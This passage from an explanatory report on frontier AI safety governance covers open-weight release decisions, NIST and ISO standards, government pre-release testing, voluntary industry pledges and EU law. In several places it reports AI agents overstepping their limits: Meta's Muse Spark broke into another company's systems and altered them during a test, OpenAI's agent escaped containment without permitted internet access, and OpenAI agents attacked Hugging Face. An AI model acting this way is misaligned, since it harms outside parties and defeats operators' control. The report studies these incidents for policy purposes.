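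Meta has also become less committed to openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The day after the date on its new framework, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, and kept the model's weights private. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said the family would include open models too. The framework lets Meta decide case by case whether to publish a model's weights, and requires it to update the model's preparedness report if it publishes them later.

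In August 2026 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that the cause was the same fault in Irregular's test environment that had affected Anthropic's models. The model reportedly also made changes inside the other company's system. Meta promised a full account. Because Meta had kept the weights, it could still retrain or restrict the model. If it had published them, every downloaded copy would have kept the same tendencies.

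### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. In the twelve days between, the company could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

Moonshot's main safeguard against hacking was a change to the model's training, which would remain in effect after users downloaded the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

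Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and from IT之家. The last column is based on a total of 21 tasks, which is probably correct because all five scores equal a whole number of tasks out of 21.

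| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If that inference is right, the safeguard made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck, so the figures are weak evidence that removing the data did anything. The ten-task improvement over Kimi K3 is much harder to explain by luck, and is good evidence that the new model is far better at hacking.

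Even at face value, the effect is small. The extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or one sixth. Most of the ability seems to come with general skill at coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison also leaves out the most important attack on open weights, training the missing knowledge back in. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model, and a criminal would ignore a licence that prohibited this.

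Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Maier calls such comparisons rare and suggests asking other developers for them. Removing data may work better in fields where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with ordinary skills, but these results cannot show whether it does.

Moonshot gave a second reason for going ahead. According to The Indian Express, the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. IT之家 lists results consistent with this claim. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, while three leading closed models scored between 83% and 100%.

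### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, made the same promise afterwards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed all three among the companies that had not published one, and in December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, which included none of the three. Moonshot appears on neither list. China also has its own AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul promises, according to a Carnegie Endowment article that METR cites. But without published frameworks, outsiders can't tell how capable a model would have to be for these companies to keep its weights private.

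China's government may set firmer limits. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. But the draft may do little about open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

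### The marginal-risk argument for open release

Moonshot's reasoning is a version of an argument that supporters of open weights often make. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The right comparison is with what people can already do using other available models.
2. Compared with that, one more release adds little risk.
3. An estimate made at release will stay roughly right afterwards.
4. The benefits of open weights outweigh a small added risk.

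Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with the best closed models, but filters and account checks may prevent attackers from using those models' full capabilities. NIST, the US standards agency, published a test of the earlier Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. However, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks, which can make a weaker model more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

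Supporters can reply that skilled attackers often get past the safeguards on closed models. A better reply is that DeepSeek's open-weight model scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so releasing K3.1 Pro adds little to what was already available, at least in this one skill. But that argument depends on DeepSeek's decision to release its model, which needs its own justification.

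Meta's framework can judge a model's risk against two different baselines. It counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. But in Meta's uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group may use existing AI models. A model could therefore look dangerous when compared with having no general-purpose AI, but harmless when compared with existing models.

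Open models can become much more capable in a short time even if each release adds little. Moonshot's aim does not prevent this, because its limit rises whenever a closed model improves. If the best closed model gains five points a month on some test, a developer that always stays three months behind will trail by 15 points, but its open models will also gain five points a month. The gap may also be shrinking. The Decoder reports that the UK institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

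Moonshot replies that capability should spread gradually, which gives defenders time. This is a serious point because software makers can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws, but they have to finish before open models catch up and can exploit those flaws. Moonshot also argues that open models will help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review, but such software is the least likely to have been fixed in time.

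After a developer publishes a model's weights, people may find better ways to use the model, and the developer cannot then withdraw it. The UK institute describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An old model adds less marginal risk once newer ones overtake it, as supporters of open release can argue, but it can still do everything it could do before, and it may be the best model available to someone whom every hosted service has banned. Meta has a more useful answer, which is to train a model on dangerous tasks before release. This lets Meta anticipate some of what users will do, but not methods that nobody has invented. A developer that wrongly holds back its weights can publish them later, but it can't undo a wrong release, which is a good reason to demand a wider safety margin for open models than for hosted ones.

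Open weights let researchers inspect a model independently, and let organisations use it to examine their own code without sending that code to another company. Critics can object that hosted access gives defenders much of this at less risk, as when Google offered Gemini 4 Argon first to trusted cybersecurity teams. But a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not be on anyone's list of trusted defenders. Meta admits that it cannot measure these benefits well, and the risks are also hard to measure. The case for release therefore weakens as the harm from a model's worst plausible misuse grows, even if the added risk looks small on the day of release.

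## Standards and official guidance: NIST and ISO

The developers described so far choose their own tests and thresholds and mostly judge the results themselves. Public standards could give outsiders something to compare those choices with, but the international standards were largely designed for narrower AI systems. American guidance for frontier models is voluntary and still partly in draft, and the US government keeps its own test for dangerous hacking abilities classified.

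### NIST's framework and its companions

The best-known American guidance is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for which risks, and it continues throughout the process. For each system, staff map the risks by working out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. They then measure those risks with tests and other evidence. They manage them by deciding which matter most, what to do about each, and how to respond if something fails.

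NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and does not check whether organisations that cite its AI Risk Management Framework follow it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version for critical infrastructure operators.

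NIST completed a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile, which is also voluntary, lists twelve risks and suggests about 200 actions. One of the risks is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the NIST document closest to a company's safety framework. A "dual-use" model has ordinary uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) summarises it as guidance mainly for the original developer, from threat modeling and evaluation to deployment, monitoring and disclosure. NIST's document is a second draft, and its comment period ended on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute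 of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed it as under consultation, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

### The two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that committees of experts agree on by consensus. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation. Before looking for risks, the organisation sets the scope of the work and its risk criteria, which it uses to decide which risks matter and which it will accept. ISO 31000 is a set of guidelines, so nobody certifies organisations against it.

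ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, records, internal audits and a way to correct failures. The organisation can hire an independent certification firm to inspect the system. A certificate confirms that the organisation manages its AI work as the standard requires, but does not establish that any particular model is safe.

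### A novice and a biological weapon

Suppose a novice with little laboratory experience wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. With invented figures, a company following ISO 31000 might proceed like this:

1. It sets its criteria. It will accept at most a 100-in-a-million chance per year that its model makes the difference in a successful attack.
2. It identifies the risk, including who might try, at which stages the model could help, and what already stands in the way.
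3. It analyses the risk. Staff estimate that 50 novices a year will seriously try, and that an unprotected model would raise each one's chance of success from 1 in a million to 10 in a million. The model therefore adds about 50 × 9 = 450 in a million per year.
4. It evaluates the risk. Since 450 is more than 100, the company cannot release the model as it is.
5. It treats the risk. Filters and account checks remove nine tenths of the increase, which leaves 45 in a million. The company compares again and finds the residual risk acceptable.

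The company also records its reasoning and repeats the analysis when circumstances change. If 150 novices were trying instead of 50, the residual risk would be 135 in a million, and the same model with the same filters would exceed the limit.

OpenAI handles the same case differently under its Preparedness Framework, which already lists biological weapons as a risk. Staff therefore test whether the model reaches the High threshold, which means it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training. If it does, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

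This process does not require anyone to estimate how many people will attempt an attack or how likely they are to succeed, so it rates the model's ability but not the likelihood of a successful attack. If the number of would-be attackers tripled, the rating would stay the same. The process also has no equivalent of the 100-in-a-million limit, so the people deciding must judge what "sufficiently" means.

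OpenAI could fairly reply that the figure of 50 novices would be a guess, and that a precise answer based on guesses can mislead. ISO 31000 also lets an organisation describe likelihood in words and choose its own limit, so a company could follow every step and still accept a very large risk. But following the steps would require the company to state its assumptions and its limit, which outsiders could dispute if the company published them. Anthropic's Risk Reports do some of this. They rate each risk in words such as "low", but don't set a numerical limit in advance.

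### What the Oxford comparison found

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares in detail the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and safety standards from other fields. The team was led from Oxford and included staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates companies' frameworks.

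The researchers found that the frameworks link their thresholds to likelihood and severity only implicitly, and rarely justify the levels they set. It is also unclear whether thresholds for different dangers represent the same amount of risk. Aviation, by contrast, uses a single limit, equivalent to one catastrophic failure per 114,155 years of continuous flying.

Other gaps appear earlier in the process. ISO 31000 describes how to search for risks, while most frameworks start from a fixed list and give little detail on how a company would find risks missing from it. The frameworks rely heavily on model evaluations but rarely explain how staff combine several results into one judgement about risk. Some let a company rely on results from a similar earlier model. The medical-device standard allows a company to reuse results from a similar device only after a systematic study of how the differences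 between the two could affect safety. The researchers could not tell whether AI developers do anything comparable.

The comparison also found practices in the frameworks that standards bodies could learn from. Several companies use quick tests to decide when a model needs a deeper assessment, a step that general standards rarely include. Some invite outsiders to attack their safeguards, and some give models extra tools during tests to approximate what users will build. Anthropic, Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the comparison, but frameworks still commonly lack a stated limit.

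*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, turns these gaps into a research agenda covering all five stages of the process. It sorts the problems into three kinds: those where experts lack scientific or technical agreement, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it properly. For the missing likelihoods, for example, developers need research if nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an attack, but they need pressure if they could make a rough estimate and prefer not to publish it.

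One problem arises at the start, when an organisation is supposed to define a system's intended use. Engineers can list the ways people might misuse a medical device because it has a specific purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer has no obvious point at which to stop listing possible misuses. The researchers propose no solutions, and they warn that some stages may have few listed problems only because experts understand them poorly.

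The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, has published guidance on many of the same steps. It described the main components of a safety framework in a November 2024 brief, and in April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessment. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Forum's work as an example of specific technical guidance that is easy to update, whereas committees review ISO standards every five years. But the guidance concerns the conduct of the Forum's own members, who can disregard it without penalty.

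### NIST's work in 2026

NIST has published several narrower documents this year. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments until 31 March on how to run automated tests of language models and agents. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on 24 November, running until 22 February, on how to measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Good uplift studies would help with step 3 of the example above, since they could show how much a model raises a novice's chance of success, though not how many novices want to try.

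ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications. NIST's testing centre, first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

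In October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to the summer's break-ins with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, the stages that OpenAI's framework had covered poorly. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. It recommends that developers prepare for such incidents, detect and stop them, confirm that containment works before resuming, and report what happened to the affected parties, the government and the public.

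National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes recommended practices for developers. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often, and start a training run or test only after a structured risk assessment satisfies the company's leadership. The practices also cover near-misses and the use of independent outside auditors.

The definition excludes actions that an operator or attacker told the agent to take. The September escape by OpenAI's agent clearly fits the definition, because the agent was supposed to have no live internet access. Gemini's intrusions in May are harder to classify, because the testing firm had named a target that shared its name with a real company. A developer could argue that the model was following instructions, even though nobody intended the result.

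### Government testing before release

The US government also tests some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give NIST's centre access to unreleased models. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). It examines the models' effects on national security and public safety, and can continue testing after release.

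President Trump added a second arrangement by executive order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement. NIST has an advisory role. The process measures only cyber abilities, so it does not cover the case of the novice with a biological weapon.

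Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the voluntary framework for cooperating with developers. The White House nevertheless had no plans to publish that framework, though officials showed companies a draft on 4 August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

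Publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would help criminals. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the government may want to keep what it learns for its own cyber operations. These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the rules for who submits a model, when, and what happens after a bad result. Unless those rules are public, people cannot tell whether a tested model passed or only spent 30 days with the government. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

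NIST's centre has also become less open. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report carried by N+, found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned within months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The report contrasts the centre's situation with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards.

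Participation remained voluntary in late November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or with cyberattacks. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy without them if the government missed its deadline.

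### Whether to standardise now

Demand for a common standard is about to grow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December. Without a common standard, an auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises but has little basis for judging whether those promises were adequate. Auditors could also measure marginal risk against different baselines, as developers already do. A standard that set a single baseline would make their findings comparable.

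One objection to audits of this kind is that they certify paperwork, so a company could keep excellent records, hold regular reviews and earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while accepting far too much risk. OpenAI's written safety case, for example, did not prevent the September escape. A standard would be more useful if it also required evidence that safeguards work, such as the results of drills in which staff have to stop an agent.

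Critics can also object that it is too early to standardise methods. Google changed its biology test between two model generations, and Anthropic revised its policy four times in four months. A test written into an ISO standard could be obsolete long before the next five-year review. Semafor's columnist compares AI with aircraft in the 1920s, when decades of safety advances still lay ahead, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will truly certify a model as safe. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a pilot meant to speed up standard-setting, in which NIST gathers comments and prepares a thorough draft before handing it to a standards organisation.

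The objection about timing is strong for particular tests and thresholds but much weaker for definitions, baselines and incident reports, which can stay the same while the tests change. The aircraft comparison supports starting with these last three, since engineers could learn from early crashes only if someone recorded what happened. NIST's pilot also starts this way, with templates for what developers tell the public about their systems.

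## Voluntary pledges from Seoul to the White House accord

Groups of AI companies have made four main joint pledges about frontier models since 2023, and none carries a penalty. So far, pledges seem to have worked best when companies had to publish something by a fixed date, because outsiders could then see who had done it. The two pledges from autumn 2026 provide for more outside checking than the earlier ones, but they set almost no dates, and the White House accord does not require anyone to publish an audit.

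### The 2023 and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. They agreed, for example, to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report what the models could and could not do. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and Apple joined in 2024. Most of the promises were too general for anyone to say exactly when a company had broken one. For instance, the companies promised to invest in security but did not commit to a minimum amount.

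At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess frontier models for potential harms, set thresholds at which these become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate the risks, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

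The promise not to develop a model is the most demanding in any of the four pledges, because keeping it could require a company to give up its best product. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company can set them high enough that it never has to stop.

### The accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

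1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

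These layers address failures that had already happened. Four of the six signatories have confirmed that their models entered outsiders' systems. An internal checking team should also have caught the missing bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations. However, Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the practices. For example, OpenAI already had a board safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

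The wording also limits what an audit can show. In the passages quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to block 80% of dangerous requests and the auditor finds that it blocks 82%, the filter passes, even if 80% is not enough. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the accord contains no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to stop.

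The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But in American financial auditing, a listed company must publish the auditor's opinion, a public body inspects the audit firms, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of any of these. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, withhold an unfavourable report and face no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could close some of these gaps.

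The board committee is the last safeguard, and its independence will vary by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can vote out directors who oppose him.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not.

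The company signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all four pledges.

Some of the Paris promises go further than the accord. Developers must be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The accord does not mention publication, so this could partly fill that gap, at least for the two companies that signed both, but the Paris Call sets no date for it.

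Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that changed nothing could argue that it had complied. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but this does not oblige anyone to report a particular incident. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This would be a strong commitment where such standards exist, but the US government offers only voluntary guidance.

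On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before deployment, and 22 leaders endorsed it, including Canada's prime minister, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Seven weeks later, Finland, Norway and Canada signed a declaration without that requirement, though it brought in companies and France, which had not signed the September call.

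| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, report abilities and limits | None | The companies' own public reports |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, stop if the risk cannot be kept below them | February 2025 for the framework | The companies' own public reports |
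| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None in the accord; a later date for hiring auditors | Outside auditor and board committee |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10, depending on the list | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down, share information on incidents | None | Outside evaluation where appropriate; published findings |

### How well companies kept the first two pledges

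The most detailed study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight promises into a scoring rubric and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

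A company that scored zero here could still have protected its weights, because the researchers could count only public evidence and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But the promise was meant to reassure outsiders, and in eleven cases they had no public evidence that it was being kept. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

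By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul pledge's deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework that METR included in its comparison. Only eight of those frameworks had conditions for halting development, so by this rough count, at most 40% of the signatories had put the whole central promise into a published framework.

These counts measure what companies wrote, and there have been few chances to see whether they would stop work on a model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, but under a framework it had first published five months before the Seoul pledge. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, and nobody had the authority under the Seoul pledge to decide whether this was a breach.

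### Reputation

A pledge without penalties can still change what a company does if breaking it would be embarrassing, because journalists, customers and employees can hold the company to a definite public promise. In the clearest success, critics cited Google's earlier pledges when it failed to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published a short model card within weeks, and its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon was far fuller. Other pressures probably contributed, but the critics would have had a weaker complaint without the pledges.

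Embarrassment can put pressure on a company only when people find out what it did. Outsiders could see that a safety report was missing, but they could not see Gemini's intrusions, which Google disclosed only when a newspaper asked. The low scores for protecting weights fit the same pattern. The accord does not address publication, which is an important omission because a company that can keep a bad audit secret risks little harm to its reputation.

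Companies may also face little penalty for breaking a pledge, even when the breach is widely known. Critics attacked Anthropic for abandoning its promise, but seven months later its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Eight companies missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months with no obvious commercial damage.

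### Imitation

Imitation has the best record of the three ways a pledge can work. Companies copy one another, and a joint pledge can speed this up by making one company's practice the norm. Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to its main rivals before any joint pledge required them, and the number of frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. That timing suggests the deadline mattered, although European regulation was also coming.

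However, METR's counts suggest that companies copy the form of a practice more reliably than its substance. Companies can also follow each other in lowering their standards, as the clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks allow. And some important developers have not yet copied the others' practices. Moonshot, for example, has signed none of the four pledges.

### A draft for later law

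Governments can also use a pledge as a first draft of legislation. The companies that made the 2023 commitments meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments led to a federal requirement that October, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he introduced a voluntary review of models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a full circle completed in 17 months.

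The Seoul promises have lasted longer in the form of safety frameworks, which the European Union and several American states now require large developers to have. Lawmakers could demand these documents more easily once leading companies had shown they could write them.

The accord's signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology changes. Basu contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as a finished achievement. If the administration shares Sacks' view, the accord could delay federal legislation by giving politicians a reason to wait, but it is too early to tell. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not explained how it would work.

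### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Infosecurity Magazine confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Zuckerberg argued that several layers of audits and reviews should make people more confident that each company's technology will work as intended.

The best argument for self-policing is speed. The companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, and its requirement does not take effect until 2028. Companies also know their own systems better than any legislator does, and they can change a control as soon as it fails.

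But an internal team of the kind the accord describes can only help if the company's leaders act on its warnings. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the G7 summit in June that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek. This is partly self-interest, since a law would also bind competitors that make no promises. It is still a significant concession, because the accord leaves OpenAI's conduct largely to its own judgement.

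Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, has no objection to the contents of the Paris Call. He told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that such promises will never work unless regulators follow them up, because they have not worked before. The record does not fully support this, since companies did publish frameworks and safety reports. His criticism is much stronger for promises that would require a company to spend money or time.

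An earlier opinion piece, Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, compares AI with cars, noting that thousands of people died before seat belts became compulsory. Defenders of self-policing can answer that lawmakers knew which safeguard to require in cars, while nobody yet knows which safeguards will contain a much more capable model. As with technical standards, this uncertainty is a reason to delay rules about particular safeguards, but not rules about publishing audits or reporting incidents.

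The accord's first test will come on 31 December, the date by which six companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor. The public will be able to see whether each company has named one, but will learn what the auditors found only if the companies choose to publish it.

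## Laws that require a safety framework: the EU code of practice and American state laws

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect severe risks from their models. Neither California nor EU law sets a level of acceptable risk. The Commission can inspect a developer's reasoning and reject it, whereas California can generally act only when a company publishes nothing, makes false statements or breaks its own framework.

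### From the AI Act to the code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

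Article 55 is less than a page long, so a company cannot tell from it which tests are enough or when to hold back a model. Independent experts therefore spent nine months writing a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this in another way. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects these providers to test and secure their models.

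### How the safety chapter works

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process much like the one in ISO 31000. A developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
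- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights.

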